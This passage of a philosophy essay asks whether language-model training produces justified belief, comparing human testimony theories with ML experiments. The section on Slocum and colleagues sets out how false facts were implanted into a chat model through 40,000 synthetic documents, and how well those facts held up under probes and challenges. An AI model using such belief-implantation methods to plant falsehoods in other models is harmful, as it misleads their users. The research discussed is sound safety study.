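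Burge's view also suggests a reply to Hofweber and colleagues. Burge thinks that natural selection favours whatever meets an organism's needs, rather than truth, and concludes that forming true beliefs isn't a biological function. If, as he holds, human beliefs still have truth as their function, we can't infer that a model's states lack that function just because training selected for prediction. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that, whatever gives human beliefs their function, nobody has shown that a pretrained model has it too. I think neither side has clearly won, but the claim about Velm doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns belief-like states, which we identify by how they guide answers and inferences.

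To find out how strongly a model believes something, if it believes anything, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it. The probability of "1931" after the historian's words won't do, because it measures how a text is likely to continue. Instead, we give the model the question "Is it the case that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and separately of all the ways of saying no. The model's credence, meaning its strength of belief, is

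$$\text{credence} = \frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes} + \text{no}}$$

If the yes answers have a total probability of 0.45 and the no answers 0.15, the credence is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The calculation leaves out the remaining 0.40, which is on replies like "Why do you ask?" It also excludes answers such as "I am quite sure", because how confident a model is and whether it expresses the right degree of confidence are separate questions.

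This definition is useful because it applies to whole claims and works for any model. But it doesn't guarantee consistent credences. If the training text is inconsistent enough, a model could have a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation. The definition also covers only "revealed belief", so it would be unreliable for a model that could lie. And for a purely pretrained model, the probability of "yes" is a prediction about text. If the training collection were full of quiz books with trick questions, "no" might be the more likely continuation, whatever was written about the bridge elsewhere in the collection.

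So it matters what happens inside the model when it answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, borrows the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of a kind of tacit knowledge that lies between explicitly storing a rule and merely behaving as if one followed it. Two networks might both answer "Paris" to every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. The first has memorised the answer to each question separately, so altering one item changes only one answer. Only the second has tacit knowledge, because a single internal structure, which Davies calls a causal common factor, produces all its answers about the tower, and altering that structure changes them all together.

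Davies also required that the inputs and outputs have meanings, and that inputs with similar meanings share some property that leads the network to treat them alike. He thought neural networks fail the last requirement because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that it is enough for similar inputs to have nearby representations, as they do in current models. The main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on an early model, GPT-J. They changed the model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to many paraphrases while leaving most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding describes this evidence as preliminary. The effects were imperfect, and later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the experimenters had found where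 the fact is stored.

Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than consistent answers about the Velm bridge's date and age. A single common factor in the model has to account for all of those answers. Budding sets aside whether the state deserves to be called knowledge. Having a common factor doesn't make an answer justified, since a network can also have one for a falsehood.

### An experiment with false facts

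Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran the most thorough test so far among these studies of whether training on text produces something like belief. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model, and tried to give it 24 false beliefs, one at a time. The facts came in four levels of plausibility:

- Supposed events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
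- Possible but false recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each fact, they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then had another language model produce 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned the model on all of them with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so about 20 million tokens supported each fact. For comparison, they also tried telling the model the false fact in its instructions and editing the fact into its parameters with a method called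 AlphaEdit.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the false fact affected tasks that never mentioned it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The finetuned models mostly answered as if the false fact were true, including when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Models given the fact in their instructions also did well on this test, but edited models did badly. An edit can carry over to paraphrases, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, without affecting less direct tasks such as estimating a maintenance budget, which is a reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of belief. The comparison isn't exact, since they used a different editing method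 and much more complicated facts.

The researchers tested how firmly models held a false fact when it came from finetuning or only from their instructions. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models that only had the fact in their instructions often gave it up. Finetuned models mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model with supporting details from the made-up world. Giving a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more time to think made almost no difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

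Cohen's distinction between acceptance and belief fits the contrast between prompting and finetuning well. When someone puts a false claim in the instructions, the model uses it as a premise for the task but drops it when asked whether the claim is actually true, which looks like acceptance without belief. Finetuning leaves something much more like belief, though nothing in the process resembles adopting a policy.

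Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes found most of them, but missed all of the supposed events from after the training data ended and three of the five false events from before that point. One component of such a probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so a model may represent some implanted facts a little like suppositions. That would matter to anyone who, like Hofweber and colleagues, wants to separate believing from imagining, but the probe may instead have been detecting quirks of the documents,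 which used words for surprise unusually often.

Training was much less successful at implanting egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law would use it to solve physics problems, but correctly mark it as an error when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This behaviour is too inconsistent to be a belief-like state in the sense that matters here. The probability that the original model assigned to a falsehood was a good predictor of how well training would implant it, so what a model has already learned affects how further text changes it.

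For the more plausible facts, it's hard to say what further behaviour we could reasonably require of a belief-like state. I think the experiment is good evidence that gradient updates on text can produce such states, but weaker evidence that they do so in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues finetuned models that had already been through pretraining and further training as assistants, and they trained only a small add-on to the parameters. Belief usually began to appear after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about a single fact. Few facts in an ordinary training collection get that much concentrated support, and a fact about a local bridge certainly doesn't. The models were also all from 2024 and 2025, and among them the larger ones took on the false facts at least as readily as the smaller ones.

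### Whether the state rests on someone's having said so

The woman believes the date because the historian wrote it, and in one sense a model's state can also depend on what was written. If the documents had put the cake at 400°F, the finetuned model would presumably have said 400°F. But a parrot's "1931" would depend on its owner's words in the same way. Graham's account also requires the hearer to take the sentence as something that somebody is presenting as true.

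Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by putting a notice at the top of every document that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed exactly which parts were false. These notices weakened belief in the egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the rest. Yet when the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it recognized the warnings and answered no. Either the model didn't use this ability during training, or using it made no difference to what it learned.

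The apparent standing of the source made little difference either. The researchers attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one set of documents, attributed them to believable invented ones in another, and removed every affiliation in a third. Belief was about as strong in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, though it also made the documents vaguer in other ways. Agreement with the made-up world and a clear, direct statement of the false fact mattered much more than realism. Variety did little for direct questions about the fact, but it greatly improved performance on indirect ones.

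This is less damning than it may look, because a sensible person also gives weight to agreement between many documents, and here every document on the subject agreed. The experiment never had a credible source contradict a dubious one, which is when we would most want credibility to count.

The notices are harder to explain away. Suppose a woman reads a page headed "Everything below is false", understands the heading, and believes the date on the page anyway. Even if the date is right, the Acceptance Principle gives her no entitlement to believe it, because it covers only what someone presents as true. Now suppose she reads an honest local history with no such heading, but would have believed it just as firmly with one. A simple reliabilist may still call her belief justified, provided that few of the pages she comes across are false. A reductionist won't, since her belief isn't based on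 any reason to think the page is reliable. On Burge's view, she seems not to understand the sentence as somebody's assertion, so she isn't exercising the capacity that gives a hearer her entitlement.

One further result points the other way, so it is still uncertain how far a pretrained model resembles this woman. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations with instructions saying that the facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. Once those instructions were removed, the model did not believe the facts. They suggest that the updates affected how the model plays a role rather than how it normally answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but did not always prevent it. So gradient updates can train a model on a text without making it treat what the text says as true, at least when the model is learning to give the answers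 as part of a pretence.

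## How much human readers check and how much justification requires

The training procedure doesn't check the sentence about the Velm bridge before the update. This counts against the model only if a human reader checks what she reads and her justification depends on checking.

Suppose the historian writes that the bridge opened in 1931, that it cost £40,000, that it rained during the ceremony and that the mayor cut the ribbon. The woman reads these claims without asking whether the historian might be lying or mistaken. But if the historian wrote that the mayor was nine years old, she would question it. She is ready to resist such a claim the whole time she reads, even though the actual page contains none. Philosophers who want hearers to check what they are told have mostly meant this readiness.

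### What philosophers ask of the hearer

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) attacks the view that a hearer may presume, without evidence, that a speaker is trustworthy. She calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". On her definition, a speaker is trustworthy about a statement if he makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter, so that what he sincerely says about it would be true. We know from common sense that people are often insincere or not competent. If a significant share of statements are false, we shouldn't infer that the next one is true merely because somebody made it.

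A defender of the presumption can say that it lapses as soon as the hearer notices a warning sign. Fricker argues that if the hearer doesn't have to watch for such signs, she is allowed to believe blindly, and if she does, her task is hardly different from assessing the speaker, so little remains of the right to presume. Fricker therefore holds that the hearer must always assess the speaker, but may take him to be sincere unless she observes symptoms of duplicity. The hearer may also take him to be competent on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast.

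The date of a bridge presumably isn't one of these matters, so Fricker would require the woman to know something about the historian's abilities or circumstances, for example that he had access to the council's records. She would need to know much less to believe a stranger about what he ate for breakfast.

The assessment Fricker requires of a hearer takes less effort than it sounds. She says it would be absurd to demand the vetting a security service does, and that monitoring is typically non-conscious. The hearer may have no idea which features of a speaker's manner she responded to. She need only be able to defend her trust by saying something like "Well, she seemed perfectly normal", and to know that she can generally tell whether a speaker is trustworthy. She is monitoring the speaker as long as, throughout the conversation, she would register any signs of untrustworthiness and respond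 appropriately.

Philosophers call this kind of condition counterfactual sensitivity because it concerns what the hearer would have done if things had been different. Fricker thought that requiring it favours reductionism. But Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as anti-reductionists, argue that their side can and should require it too.

Goldberg's example is a woman called Polyanna, who never considers that a speaker might be insincere or mistaken. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert, 2025) describes a case in which Erika tells her something and she believes it. Polyanna has no reason to doubt Erika, but she would have believed her just as readily if she had one. Goldberg holds that Polyanna's belief is unjustified. An ordinary hearer might have the same conversation, form the same belief and be justified. The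 two would differ only in how they would have responded to a worse informant.

Goldberg suggests that ordinary hearers meet the condition because unconscious processes constantly compare what they hear with what they already believe. When the two conflict, the hearer may start to reflect, and may then reject the report or decide that her old belief was wrong.

Jennifer Lackey requires positive reasons as well. Smith (2023), in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, places her between the two camps because she thinks both the speaker and the hearer must contribute to the justification. The speaker has to be a reliable reporter, and the hearer needs some reasons for relying on him. These reasons don't have to justify the belief by themselves, as they would on standard reductionism, but they must at least make it not irrational to rely on him. Lackey's example of a notebook dropped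 by aliens helps show why sensitivity might not be enough. The finder may be quick to spot a human liar, but she has no idea what an honest or dishonest alien diary looks like, so her not noticing anything wrong is very weak evidence that the notebook is honest.

Burge's default entitlement is less demanding than any of these views. Herbert reads him as saying that a hearer loses this entitlement only when stronger reasons against the claim are available to her. On this reading, it doesn't matter whether she would have responded to such reasons in other circumstances, so Polyanna is entitled to believe Erika.

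### What readers do with a false statement

Psychologists associate Descartes with the view that the woman first understands a sentence and then judges whether it is true. They associate Spinoza with the view that understanding the sentence already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes a further step for which she may not have the time or attention.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) showed people statements, told them after each one whether it was true or false, and sometimes interrupted them as they took this in. The interruptions tended to make people misremember false statements as true, but not true statements as false. The Spinozan picture, in which people believe a statement as they understand it and can reject it only in a second step, predicts this result if the interruptions prevented that second step. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave people crime reports in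 which the colour of the print showed which statements were false. When readers had to do another task at the same time, the false statements influenced the prison sentences they recommended.

Other psychologists found limits to the effect. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) argued that it depends on how much you learn from finding out that a statement is false. If you learn that "the shop is open" is false, you know the shop is shut, whereas learning that a made-up word doesn't mean "star" tells you almost nothing. They didn't find the effect for statements that were informative when false. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that readers with relevant background knowledge could reject false statements even when interrupted. So people may be most inclined to believe automatically when they know nothing relevant to the claim. The woman is in roughly this position with the date of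 an obscure bridge, if the date is plausible.

Dan Sperber and colleagues take a more favorable view of readers in "Epistemic Vigilance" (2010), arguing that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against being misinformed by others. According to Herbert, they suggest that some of these mechanisms may draw on the abilities we use to choose partners for cooperation, such as noticing who is reliable and who cheats. Herbert also cites Peter Graham's idea of a more general filtering system, which responds to a speaker's track record, his manner, and whether his claims fit with what the hearer believes.

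The automatic-belief account and the vigilance account conflict less than they seem to. A mechanism could respond quickly to claims that clash with what a reader knows, and do nothing about claims her knowledge doesn't bear on. She doesn't consciously examine every sentence on either account. If the Spinozan, automatic-belief account is right, she has no check before belief. The model would then be like her in lacking a check before the update, and the question would be whether anything later undoes a false belief.

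Smith thinks that background beliefs do more than alert us to doubtful testimony. In his example, you are mildly interested in baseball and get your news from a friend who has always been right about it. She tells you that a player is batting .350 this season, meaning he has got a hit in 35% of his at-bats. You are surprised, because he batted only .130 last year, but you know that players have good and bad seasons, and you believe her. If she had said he had a perfect average, you would have hesitated and wondered whether she was joking or he had played only a few games.

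Smith says that he is claiming more than counterfactual sensitivity. When you accept .350 without further questions, your background information also helps to produce your belief. You understand the figure, compare it with players' usual averages, and draw on what you remember of your friend's record, mostly without being aware of it. In the same way, the woman's belief that the bridge opened in 1931 rests on both the sentence and what she already knows about bridges, books and historians.

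Smith concludes that a speaker's word is never sufficient for a justified belief, because the hearer must also use it and her background information properly in forming the belief. If your friend is selling you a table and says there is nothing wrong with it, and you believe her because you feel affection for her, your belief isn't justified. Smith allows that anti-reductionists could modify their view to include this requirement, since it doesn't demand that the hearer have additional reasons for trust. He also allows that background information can lead people astray, for instance when one vivid memory has too much influence. So if earlier learning affects how a person takes in a new claim, it doesn't follow that she takes it in well, and the same is true of a language model.

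### Whether people monitor well enough

If justified belief requires monitoring, people need to be able to do it. Shieber (2012), in *Against Credibility*, argues that the requirement is untenable given the evidence about how speakers and hearers interact. He makes a similar argument against epistemic vigilance in *An Idle and Most False Imposition* (2023), citing more than fifty years of social psychology research that suggests we are not very good at detecting deception, honesty or competence. He proposes that we pay more attention to the social status of the people we talk to than to whether they are telling the truth.

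In the typical experiment on lie detection, students watch short videos of strangers, half of whom are lying, and say after each video whether the person told the truth. Guessing would score 50%. Herbert quotes a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo of 384 research samples, which found detection rates within a few points of 50%. This was also true when the judges were professionals, when the stakes were high, and when people were judging someone they had known for a long time.

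These results count against Fricker's claim that insincerity very often shows in a speaker's manner. They matter much less for a reader, who can't see or hear the speaker. Herbert distinguishes monitoring the world, such as noticing that someone is fidgeting, from monitoring one's own mind, such as noticing that a claim conflicts with what one believes. Lie-detection studies test the first kind. A participant who watches a stranger talk for half a minute usually has nothing to compare the story with, so the studies don't show that the woman would miss a claim that the mayor is nine years old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites psychologists who argue on empirical grounds that people monitor better than Shieber's argument implies.

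Herbert presents a different problem for anyone who thinks justification requires monitoring because monitoring makes beliefs reliable. He describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues (1999), who had two students record six true and six deceptive statements. By deleting some of them, the researchers made three sequences, in which 75%, 50% and 25% of the statements were honest. As the researchers predicted, people judged most accurately in the 75% sequence and least accurately in the 25% sequence. People lean towards thinking that others are truthful, so they do better when others are. Someone who believed every statement, without monitoring anything, would have scored 75%, 50% and 25% on the three sequences.

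The objection comes from Michaelian (2010). If people are honest enough for monitoring to be reliable, then they are honest enough for blind trust to be reliable too. Some arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose a hearer who monitors believes 70% of the true statements she hears and 56% of the false ones. With equal numbers of each, she would judge 57% of them correctly, which according to Herbert is the figure that Michaelian charitably adopts for participants in these experiments. If a share $b$ of all statements are true, the share of her beliefs that are true is

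$$\frac{0.70\,b}{0.70\,b + 0.56\,(1-b)}$$

| Statements that are true | True beliefs with blind trust | True beliefs with monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 75% | 75% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 25% | 25% | 29% |

Monitoring helps a little in every row, but it also makes her reject 30% of the truths. Among mostly honest speakers she hardly needs it, and among liars she still ends up with many false beliefs. If she monitored better, believing 95% of truths and only 10% of falsehoods, about 90% of her beliefs would be true even if half of the statements were false. The objection therefore depends on people monitoring as badly as the experiments suggest, which is more plausible when they judge a stranger's manner than when they judge claims on a subject they know well.

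Herbert assumes for the sake of argument that monitoring would make our beliefs more reliable, but denies that this makes monitoring necessary. If Katya says that she had pasta three nights ago, Fatima's belief would be more reliable if she also checked Katya's food diary, but she can know what Katya ate from Katya's word alone. A reliabilist also cannot plausibly require people to use the most reliable method available. If shops began to sell glasses that made people's sight more accurate than normal, people without them would still know what they saw.

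Herbert also considers the view that a belief is knowledge only if the hearer gets it right through her own ability, namely monitoring. He replies that understanding what someone says is an ability too. He concludes that anyone who thinks Polyanna lacks knowledge must appeal to something other than reliability, such as a requirement of rationality. A consistent reliabilist should say that Polyanna can know what she is told if she lives among people who usually speak the truth.

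Herbert thinks most of us do live among such people because communities punish liars and most people feel guilty when they lie. He also argues that speakers have good reason to assert only what they know. These arguments are reasonable for conversation, but they support honesty better than accuracy. An honest historian can misread the council minutes, and Fricker points out that honest mistakes are harder to detect than lies. People who write anonymously also face less pressure to be honest. How far a reliabilist can do without monitoring therefore depends on what the hearer is listening to or reading.

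### Checking and being ready to balk

People rarely check sentences consciously as they read, and none of these theories requires them to. But Fricker says that when a lot depends on whether a claim is true, we are less ready to accept it without looking into the speaker's credentials. If the woman with her local history did no conscious checking, and everything else stayed the same, her belief would be just as well justified. So the fact that a model does no such checking is a superficial difference between it and a human reader.

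Counterfactual sensitivity is harder to dismiss. Suppose that for one afternoon a drug removes the woman's readiness to balk and does nothing else. She reads that the bridge opened in 1931 and believes it. If the page had said that this steel bridge opened in 1391, she would have believed that instead. Fricker and Goldberg would say that her belief isn't justified. A simple reliabilist could count it as justified, as with the reader who would have ignored a heading that called the whole page false. On Herbert's reading of Burge, she is entitled to her belief because nothing available to her counts against it. So whether a lack of sensitivity matters depends on which theory of testimony is correct.

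Those who think justification requires sensitivity to signs of untrustworthiness can't require much of it. Fricker says at one point that the hearer would pick up any such signs, but hardly anybody meets that standard. Sensitivity also varies with the subject. A reader who knows nothing about engineering might believe in the steel bridge of 1391 even without the drug, yet be hard to fool about football. If she is still justified in believing an accurate history of bridges, fairly patchy sensitivity must be enough.

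The lack of a checking step in training doesn't mean that training lacks sensitivity. A mechanical coin slot can reject a washer because the washer is too small and falls through a gap, without a separate inspection stage. Checking also doesn't guarantee sensitivity, since a reader could ask herself after every sentence whether it was true, always answer yes, and be no better off than someone who believed everything without checking.

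To find out whether a training process is sensitive, we have to change the text and compare what the model ends up believing, if it believes anything. We should vary the plausibility of the claim and the quality of the source separately, since a reader can notice one and miss the other. The woman might balk at 1391 wherever she read it, but believe 1913 even from a source known to be unreliable. The model we test should also have already learned a good deal, as she has.

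Even a very sensitive process would fail Fricker's test if it worked like the coin slot, because she thinks a hearer must understand that speakers are people who can lie or make mistakes. She calls someone who believes what he hears without understanding this a simple truster, and suggests that children go through such a stage. She thinks only a reliabilist can make sense of the idea that simple trusters can gain knowledge from what people tell them. Yet her later, hybrid view exempts young children from the demand for positive reasons. Anyone who accepts that exemption but denies testimonial justification to a model because it has no conception of a speaker needs to explain why the same lack is excusable in a child.

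## What sorts true claims from false ones during training

The woman reading about Velm would doubt a claim about a nine-year-old mayor or a steel bridge from 1391, and on some theories her justification depends on her readiness to do so. A single gradient update includes no such check. In fact, the less probability the model gave the year on the page, the more the update raises that year's score. If training resists bad sources and implausible claims, the resistance must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the developers' choice of texts, from what the model has already learned about kinds of source, or from truths being easier to predict than falsehoods.

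### Choosing the texts

To prepare web data for training, developers extract the text from an enormous crawl, delete duplicates and spam, and then usually score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small program that predicts how good a page is. Its standard for "good" depends on the examples it was trained on.

Dolma 3, the open corpus that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its Olmo 3 models, is one of the best documented. Its developers trained a classifier to distinguish the kind of text they wanted, such as helpful answers to people's questions, from ordinary web pages. They dropped the pages that scored worst and repeated the ones that scored best. For an earlier corpus, FineWeb-Edu (2024), Hugging Face had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages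 that the classifier scored 3 or higher.

Neither classifier compares a page with any record of the facts. Changing the correct date in the local history from 1931 to 1913 would hardly affect its score, while filling the page with misspellings and advertisements would probably lower it. These filters measure something like how clear and informative the writing is, so they reduce the share of false claims only to the extent that such claims are more common in badly written pages. Suppose 10% of web pages about local bridges give a wrong date, and a filter keeps 60% of the accurate pages but only 40% of the inaccurate ones. The share of pages with a wrong date then falls from 10% to about 7%.

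Developers have an indirect check on accuracy. They often choose between filters by training a small model on the text each filter selects and comparing how well the models answer exam-style questions. A model trained on text with too many errors about photosynthesis should score worse. This check would miss errors about the bridge at Velm, which no exam covers.

Readers benefit from selection too. Suppose the woman found the local history in a public library. An editor may have questioned the date before publication, and a librarian chose the book over others, so the woman was less likely to meet a false date there than in a leaflet handed to her in the street. On a reliabilist view, the editor and librarian help her even if she has never heard of them, just as the publisher's fact-checker does, and a filter can help a model in the same way. A reader like her usually also has the reductionist's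 reason for trust, because she knows roughly how books get into libraries.

A fairer comparison for the model is a girl whose aunt removed the worst books from the house before the girl learned to read. This makes the girl's beliefs more likely to be true, but she has no reason to think so. How the aunt chose the books also matters. An editor queries a date because it looks wrong, whereas a quality classifier is more like an aunt who threw out everything badly written, whether or not it was true.

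Filtering therefore supplies only a little of the sensitivity that Fricker and Goldberg ask for. The filter would probably have removed the historian's page if he had been careless in every respect, but if he had written well and misread the council minutes, the page would have stayed in and the model would still have been updated on it. Fricker and Goldberg also want the hearer herself to have this sensitivity, rather than whoever chooses what she reads.

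### Learning which sources deserve weight

A reader learns from experience whom to believe. After finding several errors in a guidebook, she gives less weight to its other claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024; first released in 2023) was the first paper to show clearly that ordinary training can have a similar effect on a language model.

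They used Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. In the first stage, they referred to these people by aliases. A training item might pair a question about what "xyz" did with the answer "Queen". A separate item, which they called a definition, stated who xyz was. It consisted of a tag, the alias and a name, such as Cleopatra.

The tags were random six-character strings. One appeared only on definitions that were consistent with the questions and answers, and the other only on definitions that weren't, such as one that identified an alias as Socrates when the answers about that alias were false of Socrates. Nothing in a definition showed whether its tag was reliable, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting separate documents.

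In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it questions about the people behind these aliases. It did better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Across 20 runs with different tags, aliases and groupings, the difference was small but statistically significant.

This is close to the test we wanted, because it varies the source while keeping the content comparable. The model's losses on the two kinds of definition were also nearly identical, so it had learned to reproduce their wording about equally well. But when answering questions, it used the information in them to different extents.

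The tag could outweigh other evidence. In one variation, each tag correctly indicated whether a definition fitted the questions and answers 95% of the time. The model then made more use of definitions that had the good tag but conflicted with the questions and answers than of definitions that had the bad tag but agreed with them. People sometimes do the same when they believe a respected encyclopedia over their own notes.

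There are several reasons not to make too much of this experiment:

- Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Smaller models may not have known enough, for instance that Socrates didn't live in the UK. A much smaller model trained from scratch on a game with numbers did show a weak version of it.
- The effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.
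- It weakened as the batches grew and practically disappeared when one batch contained nearly all the data, although the model's general performance also got worse.
- All the data were artificial, and the researchers leave it to future work to reproduce the effect on the kind of text that developers really use.

In the strangest result, the model answered direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" better for definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen in the first stage, than for definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers say they are unsure why. If the model had merely learned to discount the unreliable tag, it should do better with the new tag than with the unreliable one, but not better than with the reliable one, whose definitions had always been correct. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages together, the model did better with the reliable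 tag than with the new one, as one would expect.

The paper proposes two possible mechanisms. After the first stage, an update on a definition with the reliable tag may change the parameters in a way that also improves answers to related questions, while an update on one with the unreliable tag does so less. Its gradient measurements support this explanation. Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of definition in different places and draw more on one of them. In the main version of the experiment, probes of the model's internal activity didn't reveal which tag an alias had come with, so the model probably wasn't recalling the source and then deciding whether to trust it.

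*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same result in terms closer to a reader's reasoning, with a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains why its statements fit the rest of the data. The choice between these descriptions matters less for Goldberg's theory than for Fricker's. Suppose a guidebook once misled the woman, and she has since retained less of what it says, though she has forgotten why. She still has some of the sensitivity that Goldberg wants. Fricker would also want her to understand that guidebook writers can be mistaken, and neither random tags nor aligned gradients show that a model understands this.

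Real texts differ in style, even though they don't come with tags. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, finetuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, each written in a different style. One might read like a newspaper and place the person's birth in Nanjing in 2012, while the other began "Once upon a time" and placed it in Paris in 1803. The researchers then tested which version the model assigned a higher probability when each was stated in a short, plain sentence.

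The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel about 64% of the time and to social media about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It preferred good spelling to bad spelling about 60% of the time and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger models.

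To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented two groups of newspapers and made one group agree more often with the other biographies in the training data. The model came to favour that group, even on people for whom there was no other evidence. When both groups had equal support, it favoured neither. It could also learn the preference when the good sources were marked only by whether their issue numbers were above or below 1,000. The researchers reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by giving the novels nine times as much support. In an experiment by Slocum and colleagues, all the documents about a false fact agreed, and how reputable their sources appeared made little difference.

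In a further comparison, the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography instead of the beginning, and the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. A model of this kind processes each token using only the ones before it, so a name at the end cannot affect how it processes the biography. The woman, by contrast, can go back and doubt the date if she reaches the last page of her local history and learns it was a spoof.

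Earlier text on a page can also indicate how reliable the rest is. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that falsehoods tend to occur together, so a model can predict text better by tracking whether the text so far has been true. They trained very small models on sequences of two questions and answers, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In each sequence, either both answers were correct or both were random. A model that detects a wrong first answer can stop predicting a correct second one.

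If half of the sequences are true, distinguishing true beginnings from false ones reduces the loss on the second answer by up to one bit. If 99% are true, the reduction is only about 0.08 of a bit, yet the models still developed this distinction internally, after first memorising the individual facts. "True" here meant the answer that usually went with the question in the training data, so the models would have treated a common error as true.

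The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues use news articles in which annotators marked about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so an honest report that a strike and a march had both been called off would count as containing two falsehoods.

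Trained models are often bad at discounting a source, even when the prompt contains a warning about it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions, along with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, and even when it was 0%, which is a reason to choose a different answer. They also moved more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

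*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, likewise finds that language models have difficulty with a fairly simple task of weighing sources. It suggests that developers could tag pretraining documents with information such as web addresses. Both studies examine how models use a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about how models learn from training text.

Together, these experiments make it reasonable to think that training can produce a modest sensitivity to sources. However, a model comes to favour sources that agree with the rest of its training text. The woman can compare a historian's dates with the foundation stones of churches, but a model trained only on text can compare texts only with other texts. Any support it has for trusting newspapers therefore comes from more testimony, while global reductionists require support that does not come from testimony. Mathematics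 may be an exception, because the correct answer to a sum follows from the sum itself.

### Whether the truth is easier to predict

People who get an arithmetic problem right all give the same answer, while those who get it wrong give many different ones. A model might therefore need less capacity to learn the rule that produces the right answers than to memorise the wrong ones. If so, training to predict text would favour true claims even though nothing checks them. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one.

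The errors were random in one version and coherent in another, where a single false rule produced the wrong answer to every problem of the same type. Correct and incorrect solutions were equally common in both versions, so frequency could not explain any preference for the correct ones.

The usual way to measure such a preference is to check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one incorrect answer. This exaggerates the preference. Suppose an error can take twelve forms and the model gives half its probability to the correct answer, matching the training data. If it spreads the other half evenly over the twelve errors, each gets about 4%. The correct answer is then more probable in every comparison, although the model is as likely to give a wrong answer as the right one.

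Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%, however many forms the error could take. These are the results for the main set of problems:

| Parameters | Pairwise comparisons won, random errors | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one false rule |
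| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

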